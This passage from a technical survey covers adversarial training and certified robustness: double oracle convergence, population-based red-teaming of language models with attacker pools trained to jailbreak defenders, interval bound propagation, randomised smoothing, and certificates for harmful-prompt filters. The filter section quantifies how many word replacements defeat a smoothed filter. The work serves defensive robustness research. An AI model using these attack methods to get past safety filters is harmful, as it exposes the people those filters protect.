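All of this depends on the exact best-response search in step 3. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021), which extends the method to more players, explicitly assumes that each player can find a globally optimal best response. If gradient ascent from y = 0 replaces the exact search in the constructed game, it returns y = 0, and the loop stops in round 1 with an apparent gap of 0.

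According to Bighashdel and colleagues, a weaker assumption is enough for eventual convergence in finite games. Whenever an improvement exists, the search only needs a nonzero probability of finding one. Random restarts meet this condition in the constructed game, but a search that always starts from 0 does not. When a random search finds no improvement in a round, though, the developer can't tell whether none exists or the search missed it.

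Even with exact best responses, the double oracle algorithm can need a very large number of rounds. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) describe a game in which both players name a number below n. The higher number scores 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. The best reply to a mixture is never more than one above the highest number in it, so the highest number in the players' pools rises by at most one per round. Starting from random numbers, the algorithm needs on the order of n rounds. With n = 2²⁰, that is on the order of a million rounds for a game that can be described with a few dozen states. Zhang and Sandholm say that in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds usually produce strong play, even in very large games.

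No improvement to the training loop avoids the problem in general. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (2015) proves that if each player has N strategies, any algorithm needs time on the order of √N to reliably get within ¼ of the equilibrium value, even if it gets exact best responses instantly.

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses pools of language models with 3 billion parameters. Each new attacker trains by reinforcement learning over several rounds of conversation against the current mixture of defenders, and receives a bonus for differing from attackers already in the pool. The bonus is meant to prevent the loss of variety seen in earlier work, where 54.7% of the attacks from a model trained against a fixed defender were about stealing.

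They prove convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium if the bonus fades over time, but the proof assumes that each new model is nearly a best response, which reinforcement learning doesn't ensure. They measure progress by exploitability, the total that both sides would gain by switching to best responses, so a low figure could again mean that the search for those responses was weak.

Pools don't remove the difficulty of finding rare attacks either. In *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains populations of attackers and defenders for code security and jailbreaks, an untuned attacker rarely succeeds. When the attackers being compared all score zero, the update has no gradient and training stalls, so the attackers first learn six families of tactics from examples. The paper reports a fall in attack success from 36.0% to 4.6%, and warns against comparing this with Wen and colleagues' figures.

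### Propagating bounds through a network

Certified training calculates an upper bound on the harm that any perturbation in the ball can cause, without searching for attacks, and trains the defender to reduce that bound.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as the core of all recent leading methods for certified training. It begins with an interval for each pixel value, given by a centre μ and a radius r. A layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b turns these into

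μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A rectified linear unit then replaces any negative endpoint by 0. Repeating this for every layer gives an interval for each output. As *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains, the goal is a lower bound on the difference between the correct class's score and every other score. If all these differences stay above 0, no allowed perturbation changes the classification.

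Consider a network with one input t, two hidden units and a score difference of

m(t) = 1.5 − max(t,0) − max(−t,0).

This equals 1.5 − |t|, so for perturbations between −1 and 1 it never falls below 0.5 and the classification is safe. Interval propagation gives each hidden unit the range 0 to 1, which yields a lower bound on m of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, so it fails to certify the input. The two units can't both equal 1, since one needs t = 1 and the other t = −1, but separate intervals don't capture this constraint.

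With two classes, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−m)). The true worst-case loss is about 0.47, but interval propagation gives a bound of 0.97, which is above 0.69, the loss at which a mistake becomes possible. For this network, it can certify perturbations up to 0.75, half the true limit of 1.5.

Tighter methods keep track of how each unit depends on t. For t between −1 and 1, the first unit is at most (1 + t)/2 and the second at most (1 − t)/2. These limits add up to 1 for every t, which gives the correct minimum of 0.5. Tighter methods take more computation than interval propagation, which needs little more than one pass for the centres and one for the radii.

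The interval bounds can get looser with depth. If a unit has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and the input intervals all have the same radius, the unit multiplies that radius by 10. Five such layers multiply it by 100,000 unless the rectified linear units narrow the intervals. Certified training pushes the network towards weights that avoid this growth, but this restricts the functions it can learn and can reduce its accuracy on clean images.

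The share of images that a method certifies is a lower limit on the network's true accuracy under attack, and the network's accuracy against a particular attack is an upper limit. The gap comes partly from the method's loose bounds and partly from attacks that the search missed, as on the small digit classifier that Wong and colleagues checked with an exact solver.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives an upper bound on the error rate without using the network's internal structure. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ in each pixel value, and the network classifies a share p > ½ of all possible noisy copies as "cat".

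An attacker now moves the image by a distance d, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The share of cats falls most if the network's boundary is a flat wall at right angles to the move, and it then becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. The share stays above ½, so the answer remains "cat", as long as

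d < σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is about 0.32. The argument holds for any network, with any number of layers or local maxima.

The method estimates p from random samples because nobody can try every noisy copy. If the classifier labels all of 1,000 samples "cat", p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.62. If it labels all of 100,000 samples "cat", the radius rises to 0.95. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. The deployed classifier also has to label noisy copies of every image it receives and return the most common label.

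A radius of 0.95 also guarantees protection against only small changes to a CIFAR10 image, about 4 levels out of 255 if every value changes. Changing every value by 8 levels gives a perturbation of length 1.74. To guarantee a radius that large with the same noise, the developer would need about four trillion samples that all receive the same label. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the images harder to recognise.

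### Certificates for text

Both methods can cover limited changes to a prompt. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so a developer can draw a box around the lists for a word and its permitted synonyms, then propagate that box through the network. For a prompt of 50 words with four synonyms each, the boxes together cover about 10³⁵ prompts. A box that covered every possible replacement would be too large to give a useful bound.

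Smoothing has a version for a filter that flags harmful prompts. The filter looks at random selections of 10 words from a 50-word prompt and takes a majority vote. If an attacker replaces two words, a selection avoids both with probability

(40 × 39)/(50 × 49) ≈ 0.64.

The attack can therefore change the share of flags by at most 36 percentage points. A prompt that the filter flags in more than 86% of selections stays flagged after any two replacements. With five replacements, only 31% of selections avoid them all, so the method can't certify anything.

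A policy attacker rewrites the whole prompt, so these certificates cover only a small part of its Y. They also apply only to a filter's yes-or-no answer. In the game between language models, the harm is much harder to bound because it depends on a long reply and a judge's assessment of it.

### Attackers that pay for distance

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, make the attacker's problem easy by charging it for the size of the perturbation. If y is the perturbation and y = 0 is the original image, the attacker maximises

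f(x,y) − (λ/2)‖y‖².

(They write γ for λ and allow other measures of cost.) If the slope of f in y changes by at most L per unit of distance, the curvature of the difference is at most L − λ in any direction. When λ > L, the difference is therefore strongly concave, as it is for proximal equilibria with a large λ, and gradient ascent finds its single maximum.

Let ψ(x) be that maximum. By definition, f(x,y) − (λ/2)‖y‖² ≤ ψ(x) for every y, so every perturbation of length up to r satisfies

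f(x,y) ≤ ψ(x) + λr²/2.

This is an upper bound on φ(x) for a ball of radius r, and computing it doesn't require searching for the worst attack in that ball. The bound is exact when r is the distance the penalised attacker moved, because the harm from that attack equals the right-hand side. Sinha and colleagues prove the result for a budget averaged across all images, so it also covers an attacker who uses most of the budget on a few of them.

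For distant attacks the bound becomes loose, because it is calculated as if the harm kept rising at the steepest curvature found anywhere. Against x = 0 in the constructed game, L is 10. With λ = 10 the penalised attacker stays at y = 0, so ψ is 0 and the bound for attacks up to distance 4 is 80, while the true maximum is 16. With λ = 2 the bound would be 16, but the attacker's problem is no longer concave, so the developer would need a global search to know that ψ is still 0.

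Rectified linear units have kinks, so no finite L exists, and Sinha and colleagues use smooth units instead. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the attacker's problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods. The certificate was nearly tight around the perturbation size that training had achieved. For large perturbations, the developer has to lower λ below the threshold, where the guarantee no longer holds. In tests with these perturbations, the method did worse than other forms of adversarial training.

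There is a similar bound for text if the penalty is β times the KL divergence from a reference attacker y_ref, as in AdvGame. The harm is linear in the attacker's probabilities, so any β > 0 makes the problem concave in them, though not in the network's weights. An attacker that always sends prompt p has a divergence of ln(1/y_ref(p)), which gives

f(x,p) ≤ ψ(x) + β ln(1/y_ref(p)),

where ψ(x) is now the best penalised score of any attacker. For a prompt of 50 words that each have probability 1/20, the last term is 1.5 even at β = 0.01. A judge's score between 0 and 1 can't exceed that anyway. For likelier prompts the bound could be useful, but the developer has to know ψ(x). If one prompt in a million does a harm of 1 and the rest do none, ψ(x) is about 0.86, yet a sample of 100,000 prompts from the reference attacker will usually suggest that it is 0.

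### The methods on one scale

When an upper and a lower bound apply to the same defender and the same Y, φ(x) lies between them, and the gap shows how much remains unknown. For free-form prompts, the upper bounds cover only small edits or fairly likely prompts, so tests against a wider range of attackers can only raise the lower bound.

| Method | What it gives | Over which attackers | Main condition or cost |
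|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts and best-response attackers | Lower bound on φ(x) | Those the search reaches | One full attack per start |
| Estimated duality gap | Lower bound on the gap, neither kind of bound on φ(x) − min φ | Those that gradient steps reach from y* | Reads near 0 at local Nash equilibria |
| Estimated proximal gap | Neither | Those that gradient steps reach from y* | A search inside a search |
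| Double oracle, exact best responses | The exact worst-case loss of a mixture | All of Y | Global optimisation in every round, possibly for very many rounds |
| Pools with learned attackers | Lower bound for the mixture | Those in the pool or found by training | Many trained networks |
| Interval bound propagation | Upper bound on φ(x) | All perturbations in the box | Loose bounds, less flexible networks |
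| Randomised smoothing | Upper bound on the smoothed classifier's error rate, with high confidence | All perturbations within a certified distance | Thousands of evaluations per image |
| Penalised attacker, λ > L | Upper bound on φ(x) | All perturbations up to r, with a bound that grows as r² | A smooth network and a known L |
| Penalised attacker, λ < L | Neither, unless a global search finds ψ(x) | Those the search reaches | Same cost as ordinary adversarial training |
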